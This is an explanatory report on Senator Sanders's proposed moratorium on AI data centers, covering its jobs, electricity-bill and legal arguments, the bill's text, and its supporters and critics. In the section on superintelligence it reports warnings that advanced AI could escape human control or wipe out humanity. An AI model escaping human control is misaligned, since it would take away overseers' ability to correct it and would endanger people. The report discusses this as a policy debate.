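# Bernie Sanders's call for a national moratorium on new AI data centers

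## What did Sanders call for, and what reasons did he give?

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, called on December 16, 2025 for a national moratorium on building AI data centers. He was likely the first member of Congress to do so, according to Davidson's *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (2025). A moratorium is a legal halt that lasts until a set date or until stated conditions are met. In March 2026, Sanders turned the call into a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214, the Moratorium Act). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version in June.

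An AI data center is a building or site full of computers that companies use to train AI models and run them for users. It holds thousands of specialized chips, which often run around the clock. Nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, and removing that heat takes more electricity and often water. AI companies want more of these sites because bigger models take more computing power to train, and answering users takes computing power too. Sanders says a fairly small AI data center can use more electricity than 80,000 homes, and that the one OpenAI and Oracle are building in Abilene, Texas, will use as much as 750,000 homes. In December 2025, about 4,000 data centers were operating in the United States and companies were planning or building nearly 3,000 more, according to Axios figures repeated by the Daily Caller News Foundation.

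### From a jobs report to a bill

Sanders's campaign began with AI's effect on jobs. On October 6, 2025, his staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, where he is the senior minority member, published *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*. Its headline estimate was that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs within ten years. The staff's summary lists nine remedies, including a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and a tax on robots, but it does not propose a halt to data centers.

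Sanders next published an op-ed in The Guardian on December 2, titled *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*. He raised questions about jobs, privacy, teenagers who use chatbots as companions, robot soldiers, electric bills, water, and whether a super-intelligent AI could take control of the planet from humans. He promised Congress a set of recommendations but did not yet ask for a moratorium.

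Environmental groups had already called for a national moratorium. More than 230 organizations signed Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), a letter to Congress dated December 8. The letter is mostly about electricity, water and fossil fuels, with less on AI's effect on jobs. Food & Water Watch had made the same demand on its own in October and was probably the first national organization to do so, according to its *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025).

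Sanders released his video eight days after the letter, and its emphasis was quite different. According to Common Dreams, which gives the fullest account, he asked whether the billionaires behind AI lie awake worrying about working families, how people will live without jobs, and what happens to children who get their emotional support from a machine. Davidson noted that Sanders left out the climate. Sanders ended by saying that a pause would "give democracy a chance to catch up." Axios' *Democrats target data centers in AI fight* (2025) reported that line alongside a growing Democratic effort to blame data centers for higher electric bills.

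In an interview on CNN's *State of the Union* on December 28, Sanders himself spoke of data centers "raising electric bills for people in the communities." (The radio station WCBM (2025) mistakenly placed the interview on CBS's *Face the Nation*.) He sounded less sure of the remedy than in the video, saying a moratorium would "probably" be one way to slow things down. He also told CNN that the fear of AI running the world was "not quite so outrageous a concept," as Bowden reported in *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*.

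In February 2026 Sanders repeated the call at Stanford University, where he talked mostly about work and human relationships, Gambino reports in *‘Slow this thing down’*. Then, on February 23, the mayor of Denver announced a moratorium for the city. In a statement from his Senate office the same day, Sanders recalled that people had treated his proposal as "radical, fringe and Luddite" a few months earlier. He agreed with local officials about land, water and electricity costs, and gave two more reasons for a moratorium, saying that AI would eliminate tens of millions of jobs and might escape human control.

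By the time he and Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill on March 25, this last worry had become the most prominent. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) opens by presenting the bill as a pause in the development of AI "to ensure the safety of humanity." Halting data center construction had become a way to achieve that pause. Sanders's later op-ed in The Wall Street Journal, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, restates all the reasons together.

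All of these include the complaint that a few billionaires are deciding everyone's future, so the table leaves it out. A dash means the reason does not appear in the text or, for the video and the interview, in press accounts.

| Occasion | Jobs | Electric bills | Water, land or climate | Isolation and chatbots | Loss of human control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guardian op-ed, December 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
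| Video, December 16 | yes | – | – | yes | – |
| CNN interview, December 28 | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Denver statement, February 23 | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Bill announcement, March 25 | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Wall Street Journal op-ed | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Sanders had already raised the worry about losing control of AI in his Guardian op-ed, two weeks before the video. By the time he announced the bill, he was resting more of his case on it.

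### Where the 100 million jobs come from

The HELP Committee minority staff based the estimate on a chatbot's ratings. They took 15,638 task descriptions, covering 774 occupations, from O*NET, a catalog of occupations that the US Labor Department sponsors. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to classify each task as one that AI, within ten years, could not automate, could automate with a human in the loop, could automate in part, or could automate in full. The staff counted robots and other automated machines as AI. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks double, then converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced and multiplied that by the occupation's 2023 workforce. For heavy truck drivers, 47 percent of about 2.2 million workers came to 1.03 million lost jobs. The total across all occupations was 97 million.

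The estimate depends mainly on two steps, neither of which is based on observed job losses. The first is a language model's rating of tasks, which is a guess about technology over ten years. The second converts that rating into a share of workers who lose their jobs. For registered nurses, the estimated share is 40%. If software takes over a nurse's paperwork, the hospital may employ fewer nurses, or the same number may see more patients, depending on wages, demand for care and the cost of the software. The calculation does not account for these factors or for jobs that do not exist yet.

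The staff wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that the analysis had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT." Fast Company's *The US could lose 100 million jobs in the next 10 years* (2025) called the number "provocative and contestable." In The Guardian, Sanders omitted the staff's qualifications and did not mention ChatGPT, writing that his report "found" that AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs. In his February statement, he gave a smaller number but expressed more certainty, saying that AI "will likely" have a catastrophic impact, eliminating tens of millions of jobs.

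For comparison, Joseph Briggs, an economist at the bank Goldman Sachs, estimated in October 2026 that AI could displace up to 9% of workers over the whole transition, and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, adds that Briggs had earlier put the 9% at 15 million people over a decade, which is less than a sixth of the staff's total. Briggs's estimate is also a forecast, and it assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%; a much larger gain would presumably displace more people.

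The most detailed evidence on AI's effect on jobs so far comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used payroll records from ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month. It found no sign of job losses across the economy. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at the firms in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

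Young workers are the exception. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones, so employment in the more exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace. The gap was 15% a year earlier. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors do not claim this proves AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence predates ChatGPT, and it appears less strongly in national surveys than in the ADP data.

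Other researchers see the same slow hiring but disagree about how much of it AI explains. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI because people there were taking longer to find work, not because they were leaving jobs faster. The Richmond Fed calculated that workers in highly exposed occupations account for at most about a third of the nationwide fall in job finding. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US counted 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend implied. Its researchers said that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might explain part of the gap, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026).

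In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. This need not contradict the payroll data, because a graduate who cannot get a programming job and takes one in a shop is absent from programming payrolls but not unemployed.

So the staff's figure deserves little weight as a forecast, while the narrower worry about young people starting out in office work has real support, though the evidence is unsettled. The calm job market in 2026 is also weaker evidence against Sanders than it looks, because Briggs found that firms have historically waited for recessions to make automation layoffs. The share of Americans in routine jobs dropped in the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and held steady in between. The next recession will therefore be a better test than current data. *The AI layoff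 wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects both hiring and firing to stay low for one more year.

### What data centers do to electric bills

A new data center can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. Much of a utility's spending is fixed, because poles, wires and substations cost the same however much power flows through them. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on these and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so that each kilowatt-hour includes 10 cents of fixed cost. A data center that buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours over the existing wires lowers that to 8 cents for everyone. If serving it requires $50 million a year of new equipment, and the utility spreads the expense over all its customers, the fixed cost rises to 12 cents. The price of the electricity itself can also rise if demand grows faster than the supply of power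 plants.

Up to 2024, the first effect seems to have been stronger in most of the country. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal laboratory, and the consultancy Brattle (2026) calculated that average US retail electricity prices rose 23% from 2019 to 2024, no more than inflation. Their report *Factors Impacting Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* puts 2025 prices 3% above the 2019 level in real terms, on preliminary data, and attributes most of the recent growth in costs to transmission and distribution. Real prices fell between 2019 and 2024 in the states where demand grew fastest, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of the laboratory's work.

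That fits badly with the December letter from Food & Water Watch and its allies, who wrote that rates rose 21.3% from 2021 to 2024, much faster than inflation, and that data centers were the main cause. The different starting years explain part of the gap. There is much less evidence for the claim about the cause.

The state comparison could hide harm from data centers, because they may choose places where power is already cheap. EPRI, the electric utilities' research institute, tried to correct for this statistically and still concluded that data centers had modestly lowered average retail rates between 2015 and 2024. Utilities profit from selling to data centers, so an independent check would be useful. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, cites a Georgia Tech working paper that instead found a small average increase across a subset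 of US counties after the first data center arrived. Both effects are small, and both describe a period before most of the current boom. Ryan Wiser of the Berkeley laboratory wrote of future effects that "it could go either way" in his slides, *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (2025).

One large region already has this problem. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and in Washington, D.C. It holds auctions in which power plants bid for payments to be available in a future year. When forecast demand comes close to supply, the auction price jumps, and customers throughout the region pay it. According to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), written for New Jersey's utility regulator, PJM expects its summer peak to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030, largely because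 of data centers, while obstacles outside the market slow construction of new plants.

The president of Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, told Utility Dive that data centers added $29.4 billion to the charges over the last four auctions, or 46% of the total. Most of that money pays for expected demand. In the December 2025 auction, data centers accounted for $6.5 billion, according to an earlier Utility Dive report, and about $6.2 billion of that was for data centers that hadn't been built yet, which a halt on new construction would affect.

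The monitor's estimate for January through July 2026 is $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9% of the wholesale price of power (Utility Dive, 2026). If suppliers passed all of it on, a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month, roughly the US average, would pay about $9 more a month. The estimate leaves out whatever data centers add to energy and transmission prices, so the true figure is probably higher.

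Even in PJM, though, data centers account for only part of the rise in power costs. Monitoring Analytics (2026) found that the total cost of wholesale power rose 50.3% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Capacity costs tripled from a small base, and the monitor's percentages imply that they made up about a third of the increase, while energy made up about three fifths. Democracy Now!'s *Sanders and AOC Introduce Bill Imposing Moratorium* (2026) reported that the average household paid $123 more for electricity in 2025, but that figure includes increases from every cause.

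Sanders's claim that data centers raise electric bills is right for the PJM region, where the increase is large enough that families would notice. It is probably wrong for the country as a whole over the past decade. Whether it will be true nationally over the next few years is an open question that depends on how quickly new supply arrives and who pays for the power lines.

### The warning about superintelligence

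Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability across most kinds of thinking. Sanders bases his argument about it almost entirely on what other people have told him or said in public. In the Guardian op-ed, he wrote that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, had told him it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than humans. Sanders asked whether humans could then lose control of the planet.

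More capable AI would not necessarily escape human control, so Sanders needs a reason to think it might. In The Wall Street Journal, he quotes Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, as saying that "we still don't know how to make sure" the machines will not turn against us. He also cites Hinton's warning that there is a real chance AI could wipe out humanity. If companies build a system more capable than its makers without a reliable way to control it, they gamble with everyone's lives, and Sanders thinks a handful of companies have no right to do that without public consent. The argument is respectable, but Sanders gives no probability or date, and he offers readers who doubt Hinton and Bengio no independent reason to change their minds.

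In the March announcement, Sanders also cited leaders of AI companies. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, said in December 2025 that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. These statements are good evidence that some people in the industry share the worry, but they are weaker support for a halt in one country, because Hassabis and Amodei both made their agreement depend on what others do. To address this, the bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable safeguards.

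Sanders also cites a 2023 open letter as a precedent. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists, including Musk and Bengio, asked AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused, but they did not ask anyone to stop building data centers.

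## What would the bill stop, and what would end the halt?

The Moratorium Act would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes further laws on AI. Section 3(a) of the Senate version, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), defines an AI data center to include all the buildings and equipment on one site or on connected sites, as long as the same company, or companies under common control, own or operate them. The site qualifies if companies use it to develop or run AI models "at scale." It also qualifies if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the kind of hardware that AI chips usually need, which means either the capacity to supply 20 kilowatts or more to a single rack (a cabinet that holds a stack of servers) or cooling systems that bring liquid to individual components or submerge them in it.

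A 5-megawatt site that runs AI models at scale would therefore count as an AI data center, because the bill's test based on use has no minimum size. A 25-megawatt site that does no AI work, cools its machines with air and supplies each rack with 10 kilowatts would not count, but it would if its owner installed liquid cooling. So the bill could halt work on a large scientific supercomputer, or on a bitcoin mine that keeps its machines in tanks of fluid.

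The bill can cover an AI data center smaller than 20 megawatts and exempt a larger one that is air-cooled, so reports that it applies to any data center of 20 megawatts or more are wrong. *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026), an article by the law firm Troutman, makes this mistake, though a New York state bill it also describes does use the simple threshold. *Section by Section*, a summary of the federal bill, describes the two tests correctly.

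The rule on connected sites keeps an owner from splitting a large project into smaller ones on paper. Two neighboring 12-megawatt halls with liquid cooling count as one 24-megawatt site if the same company controls both, but not if each is controlled by a different, unrelated company.

The bill does not define "at scale," the term that determines whether it covers sites of 20 megawatts or less. A company that serves a chatbot to millions of people from a 5-megawatt site presumably meets the test. It is much less clear whether a university that trains research models on a few hundred chips does, or a hospital that runs one model on every scan it takes. No agency has the job of writing rules to settle this, so the Energy Department's practice, and then the courts, would probably decide it.

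### What would stop and what would keep running

From the day the bill became law, the construction or upgrading of AI data centers could not "commence or proceed." The word "proceed" means that a company with a half-finished building would have to stop work on it, whatever permits it held. The bill offers no exemption or compensation. Existing centers could continue training models and serving users, and companies could still release new models.

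The bill also doesn't define another important word, "upgrading." The Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes the halt as covering new data centers and the "expansion" of existing ones, which suggests more buildings or more power. On that reading, a company could replace old chips with faster ones. If the new chips did twice as much work per watt, a 100-megawatt center would double its computing power without any construction. But the bill's definition of an AI data center includes equipment "such as server racks," so replacing the racks with better ones looks like upgrading the data center. If courts agreed, the computing power of existing sites would stay roughly the same, apart from gains in software. On either reading, the bill probably allows a company to replace a broken chip with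 an identical one, since that is repair in ordinary English.

Developers would almost certainly sue. *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a review by the law firm WilmerHale, describes how a developer sued Hill County, Texas, for $100 million over its moratorium, which the county withdrew two weeks after adopting it. In North Carolina, a company that says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt center is suing Chatham County. These cases are only a partial guide to a federal halt, because the Texas developer argued that counties there generally lack zoning power and the North Carolina company relies on rights under state law. WilmerHale also expects developers to argue that a halt takes their property without compensation, an argument they could also make against Congress.

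Congress probably has the power to halt construction, but that power is untested. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises lawmakers, examined the question in a September report summarized by Legis1, a site that covers Congress. Congress can regulate commerce between states, and lower courts have widely treated the internet as a channel of such commerce. No court has decided whether the same reasoning extends to the data centers that the internet runs on.

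### What would end the halt

Under section 3(b), the halt would last until Congress enacts one or more laws that ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or the future of humanity;
- workers benefit from the economic gains of AI and robotics, through policies that prevent job displacement and share the companies' wealth with the public;
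- any AI data center that a company builds or upgrades afterwards does not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment, needs the consent of affected communities, receives no government subsidy, and creates union jobs with strong labor standards.

One of these laws must also expressly end the moratorium.

The conditions vary widely in how much they would demand. The bill holds "artificial intelligence products" to the "safe and effective" standard that US law sets for new drugs, but it doesn't define those products, so the term could cover a spam filter as well as the most capable models. The condition on jobs is looser, since it requires policies to prevent displacement, and a sympathetic Congress might decide that a retraining program was enough.

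Some of the results the bill requires of later data centers would be hard to guarantee. To protect other customers' bills in the PJM region, a new center would have to pay for its own wires, and someone would have to add enough supply to keep the price of power down. A center that runs on gas adds to climate change, and a literal reading of the bill's climate condition might rule out even a solar-powered one, because making its steel and concrete releases carbon dioxide.

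The ban on subsidies would conflict with state tax policy. Troutman counts 38 states that offer tax incentives to data centers. Congress cannot constitutionally order state legislatures to repeal these incentives, according to Legis1's account of the CRS report, but it could probably forbid companies to open a data center that benefits from one.

Port Washington, Wisconsin, already requires a vote before large projects can receive certain tax benefits. A national requirement for local consent would have to define "affected community", because a data center can affect power prices far beyond the area where people can hear it.

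S&P Global (2026) called the bill's plan "vague." That is a fair description of these conditions, but less so of the definition of a data center. The vagueness matters less because the conditions would not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them, or pass a law that meets them all but leaves the halt in place because it omits the clause ending it. In effect, the conditions list what Sanders wants in exchange for letting construction resume.

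The lack of an end date has more legal force, because the halt would continue if Congress did nothing. Ending it would take a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate to get past procedural objections, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. So 41 senators could keep the halt in place even if most of Congress wanted to end it. In July 2026, by contrast, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, limited her state's halt to one year. Her order pauses certain environmental permits for data centers that expect to draw more than 50 megawatts.

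### Reports, inspections and the missing penalties

The Energy Department would have to publish a quarterly report on each AI data center, including those already running. The reports would cover energy and water use, greenhouse gas emissions, wastewater, cooling chemicals, noise, wages, the number of jobs, financing, and agreements on land and utilities. The energy data would fill a gap. Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026) note in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, another CRS report, that comprehensive statistics on data centers' power consumption are not available, so researchers have to estimate it. An Energy Department study estimated that data centers used 4.7% of US electricity in 2024 and projected that they would use between 9.5% and 15.3% by 2030. The reports would continue after the halt, since the clause that ends the moratorium would not end them.

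Each report must also include a certification that the center has used no federal, state or local subsidies. Many existing centers could not truthfully provide one, and the bill does not specify what would happen to them.

The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, demand written answers and inspect sites to check compliance, and could make future permits conditional on obeying the law. The bill sets no fines or criminal penalties for a company that keeps building. The government could presumably ask a court to order the work to stop, and a company that defied the order would be in contempt. Few lenders would finance a building that federal law forbids, so most large developers would probably comply anyway. The power over permits is weaker than it sounds, because state and local governments have historically regulated data centers and the bill does not explain how the Energy Department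 would control the permits they issue.

### The ban on hardware exports

Section 4 would require the Secretary of Commerce, from the day the halt begins, to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI to any country without laws "comparable" to those that would end the moratorium. The Senate bill covers all semiconductors and any product that contains an integrated circuit, including networking equipment and data storage. *Section by Section* describes the ban more narrowly, as one on US-origin advanced AI chips and computing hardware. Whether the ban applies would depend on the buyer's purpose, so it would cover an ordinary network switch going into an AI data center but not a laptop for office work. It would also apply to shipping the hardware from one foreign country to another, or passing it to a new user within the same foreign country.

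Read strictly, the ban would probably leave no country eligible at first, because a country would need laws that do everything on the list, from government approval of AI products to union jobs at new data centers. The United States itself would not yet have such laws, which is the reason for the halt. The word "comparable" gives the Commerce Secretary some discretion, so a secretary might accept a country that reviews AI products and has strong labor and environmental laws, even if its towns cannot veto a data center. But the bill sets no procedure for this decision and does not exempt allies, so Britain and Japan would be treated like China unless the secretary found that their laws qualified.

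The bill defines "AI data center" only for section 3 ("in this section"), but section 4 also uses the term, without defining it. This makes little difference for a foreign site that trains or runs AI at scale, because section 4 covers that use separately. It would matter for a large liquid-cooled site abroad that does no AI work.

The export ban has no end date either, and lifting the moratorium at home would not lift it. The ban may be easier to enforce than the halt on construction. If the Commerce Department wrote it into its existing export regulations, the fines and prison terms for violating those regulations would presumably apply.

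### Where the two bills stand

The Senate sent S. 4214 to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. At the end of August 2026, Sanders was still its only sponsor, according to the bill tracker LegiScan (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Another tracker, PolicySoup (2026), listed no hearings or amendments that month.

Ocasio-Cortez introduced H.R. 9442, which WilmerHale calls identical to Sanders's bill, on June 24 with nine cosponsors. LegiScan shows that it had 15 sponsors, all Democrats, by the end of August. The House sent the bill to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Foreign Affairs, and neither had acted on it by then.

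Congress has put more effort into making data centers pay for their own power than into a moratorium. Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* that a moratorium was "not on the table" when the Energy and Commerce Committee prepared to vote on data center legislation in July. The committee instead approved the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aims to keep data centers' power costs off other customers' bills. On November 9, the Senate voted 73–25 to begin debate on a broad energy and infrastructure bill with a similar provision, according to *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026).

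The moratorium gained some ground after the November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, urged his party to take up a data center moratorium, among other measures, before it lost its majority. On November 17, several House Democrats and two newly elected members stood outside the Capitol and called for Congress to pass the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. They included Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which most bills reach the House floor, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

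Both bills will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would have to reintroduce them. Democrats would control the committees, but President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centers, could still veto the legislation.

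## Who opposes and who supports the moratorium, and how good are their arguments?

The Trump administration and most members of Congress in both parties oppose the moratorium. Supporters include a small but growing group of House Democrats, many environmental organizations and a few unions.

### Would a halt hand the lead to China?

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has warned that a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag" to China. *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) reports that Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with him. Fetterman also called the idea "China First" in a post reported by Fox News, and argued that Congress could set guardrails without a halt. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said a moratorium "would be idiocy" because it would let China move faster (The Washington Times, 2026).

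These critics assume that China would keep building, that the country with more computing power will lead in AI, and that leading matters more than whatever a halt might prevent. The first assumption is plausible. The second holds better for a long halt than a short one, because American companies would keep every data center they already run. A one-year halt might set them back only slightly. But the bill sets no end date, so the critics can reasonably plan for a long halt.

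Sanders mainly disagrees with the third assumption. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, the country that builds it first may not gain much. Asked about China when he announced the bill, he said that "in a sane world" the leaders of both countries would sit down to avoid creating a technology that could destroy humanity. He added that the Chinese are worried too and that the two governments should negotiate joint limits.

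That answer depends on China agreeing to limits and keeping to them, and on each side being able to check on the other. But the halt would begin as soon as the bill became law, whether or not any talks had started, so the United States would already have given up something it could have traded. The bill's export ban would leave it some leverage, since China could buy American hardware only after passing comparable laws, but that leverage shrinks as China makes more of its own chips.

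The China objection is strong against a long halt by the United States alone, but much weaker against a short halt or one that both countries adopt.

### Scarcer services and investment abroad

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, says a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services" and would hurt American competitiveness. Cy McNeill, its senior director of federal affairs, made the statement in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*.

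Rationing could happen even though existing centers would stay open. If demand for AI doubled and companies could not add capacity, they would have to raise prices, limit how much each customer uses, or answer more questions with smaller models. Better software would make up some of the shortfall. Better chips might too, if courts did not count installing them as an upgrade.

McNeill's phrase "digital services" is broader than the bill. Data centers also run websites, cloud storage and business software, and companies could still build air-cooled sites with ordinary racks for that work, as long as they did not run AI there at scale. The shortage would therefore mostly affect AI. Ocasio-Cortez replies that the shortage would be temporary, because development could continue once companies provide their own energy and stop "free riding" on the public, but her bill would require much more than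 that before construction could resume.

Part of the worry about competitiveness is that companies would build data centers abroad instead. That is normally a serious problem when only one country adopts a rule, but the export ban would block much of this movement. The ban might not fully cover chips made in Taiwan to American designs. A company might ship those directly to a third country, and it is unclear how far the Commerce Department would apply the ban to goods that never enter the United States.

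If the moratorium worked, some of the investment would probably not happen at all, and foreign companies with their own supply of chips would take some of the rest. Data Center Watch, which tracks fights over local projects, counts $64 billion of construction that community opposition has blocked or delayed, according to The Washington Times. That figure is a poor guide to how much investment a national moratorium would stop or shift to foreign companies, because a developer who loses in one county can now try the next one, which a moratorium would prevent.

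### Does a construction halt fit the problem?

In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argues that a halt on construction doesn't follow from any of Sanders's fears. Omaar says that a bill about AI safety would require companies to test their models and disclose more about them, a bill about electricity would fix how utilities and power markets divide costs, and a bill about jobs would use data center investment to build up local industry. Omaar concludes that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez started with the moratorium and then collected enough fears to build support for it.

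The history only partly fits this. Sanders warned about jobs and loss of control before he proposed a moratorium, but environmental groups proposed one before he did, mainly for other reasons.

The weakest part of Omaar's critique is that Sanders is inconsistent to call tech billionaires untrustworthy and then rely on their warnings about AI. Their warnings are easier to believe than their reassurances because the warnings could go against their financial interests. Sanders also relies on Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists whose case does not depend on what executives say.

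The objection that a moratorium doesn't fit the problems it is meant to address is stronger, but its strength depends on the problem. A halt would help with electric bills in the PJM region, where planned data centers have already pushed up costs. It would do little for workers whose employers replace them with existing models. It would limit the computing power available for training larger models, which bears on safety, but companies could keep training and releasing models at their existing sites without having to run new tests.

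Supporters can answer that the halt is a way to make Congress act. Sanders told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Congress "has done virtually nothing to control AI and robotics," and that slowing the technology would give lawmakers time to debate the rules. A stronger version of this argument is that AI companies now benefit when Congress does nothing, but under a moratorium they would lose money every month it failed to act, which would give them a reason to accept regulation.

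A Congress willing to pass the moratorium could probably pass some of the safeguards directly, since both need the same votes. Members might agree more easily on a halt than on the details of a new regulator, which would be a reason to pass the halt first. But the companies could also lobby for a simple repeal. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago and a possible presidential candidate, raised a related doubt in Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*: "A pause is fine — but then what?"

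A moratorium may be useful as a threat even if it never passes. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and has received $20 million from Anthropic. He warned that the White House was taking a risk by relying on very light regulation. If that fails, he told The Philadelphia Inquirer, "plan B is Bernie at the moment."

### Making data centers pay instead

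The most popular alternative is to let companies keep building but make them cover the costs. In March 2026, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon promised at the White House to build or buy new power sources for their data centers and to pay for the necessary grid upgrades. President Trump said the companies needed "some PR help" with people who expected data centers to raise their bills. Sanders replied that voters need more than voluntary assurances, Daly reported.

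Congress then debated whether to make such payments compulsory. A Republican bill from Senator Jon Husted of Ohio would have required utility regulators to consider charging large customers for the upgrades they need, but left the decision to the regulators. The House passed it 417–3. The Senate vote on September 30 was 57–43 in favor, three short of the 60 votes the bill needed to advance, according to Newsday's *Data center bill falls short in Senate* (2026). "They want it optional, which means zero," said Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. Democrats also had an electoral reason to block the bill, because Husted was in a close race and was campaigning on it.

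The Senate voted 73–25 on November 9 to open debate on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act and passed it 62–33 on November 19. The House approved it 249–176 on December 1 (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*), and Trump signed it into law two days later.

The law directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. It also makes utilities report separately how much power they sell to data centers. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a sponsor, expects data centers to contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under the old policy. Heinrich's office took the estimate from a report by the consultancy Grid Strategies.

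Greenwood lists Sanders among the 25 senators who voted against opening debate on the law, and Bommarito Consulting's *BAAJA Passes the Senate, 62–33* (2026) records his vote against final passage. His votes do not mean he opposes making data centers pay. Senators Jeff Merkley and Tammy Baldwin, who also voted no on November 9, both said they supported that idea but objected to other parts of the bill, including weaker environmental protections.

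Those other parts matter for the moratorium because they shorten environmental reviews and limit lawsuits against energy and infrastructure projects. Blum calls the law "very much a data center bill" because a lack of power is the main obstacle to AI construction. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump signs Mike Lee’s bill* (2026) reports that the law could make it harder for Utah residents to fight data centers. ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) reports that Merkley and his fellow Oregon Democrat, Ron Wyden, had tried to add a ban on data centers on public lands, but the Senate passed the bill without any amendments from rank-and-file members.

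The law weakens but does not eliminate the case for a moratorium based on electric bills. A data center that covers its own costs can still raise its neighbors' bills if there are too few power plants. The law should eventually ease that shortage by making power plants easier to build. The companies' White House pledge to add new supply would help more directly, if they keep it. Regulators still have to carry out the law, and Geman (2026), in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, expects more lobbying over what data centers pay.

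None of this deals with jobs or superintelligence. People who support the moratorium for those reasons are probably further from their goal now, because the law will help companies build faster.

### Would a halt cause a recession?

In late November 2026, Sanders responded on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* to the claim that stopping all AI data centers would put the economy into an immediate recession. He said of the companies that "maybe they should have thought about that" before putting so much money into a technology that their own leaders say could be very dangerous, and added, "Reap what you sow" (Tangermann, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers*).

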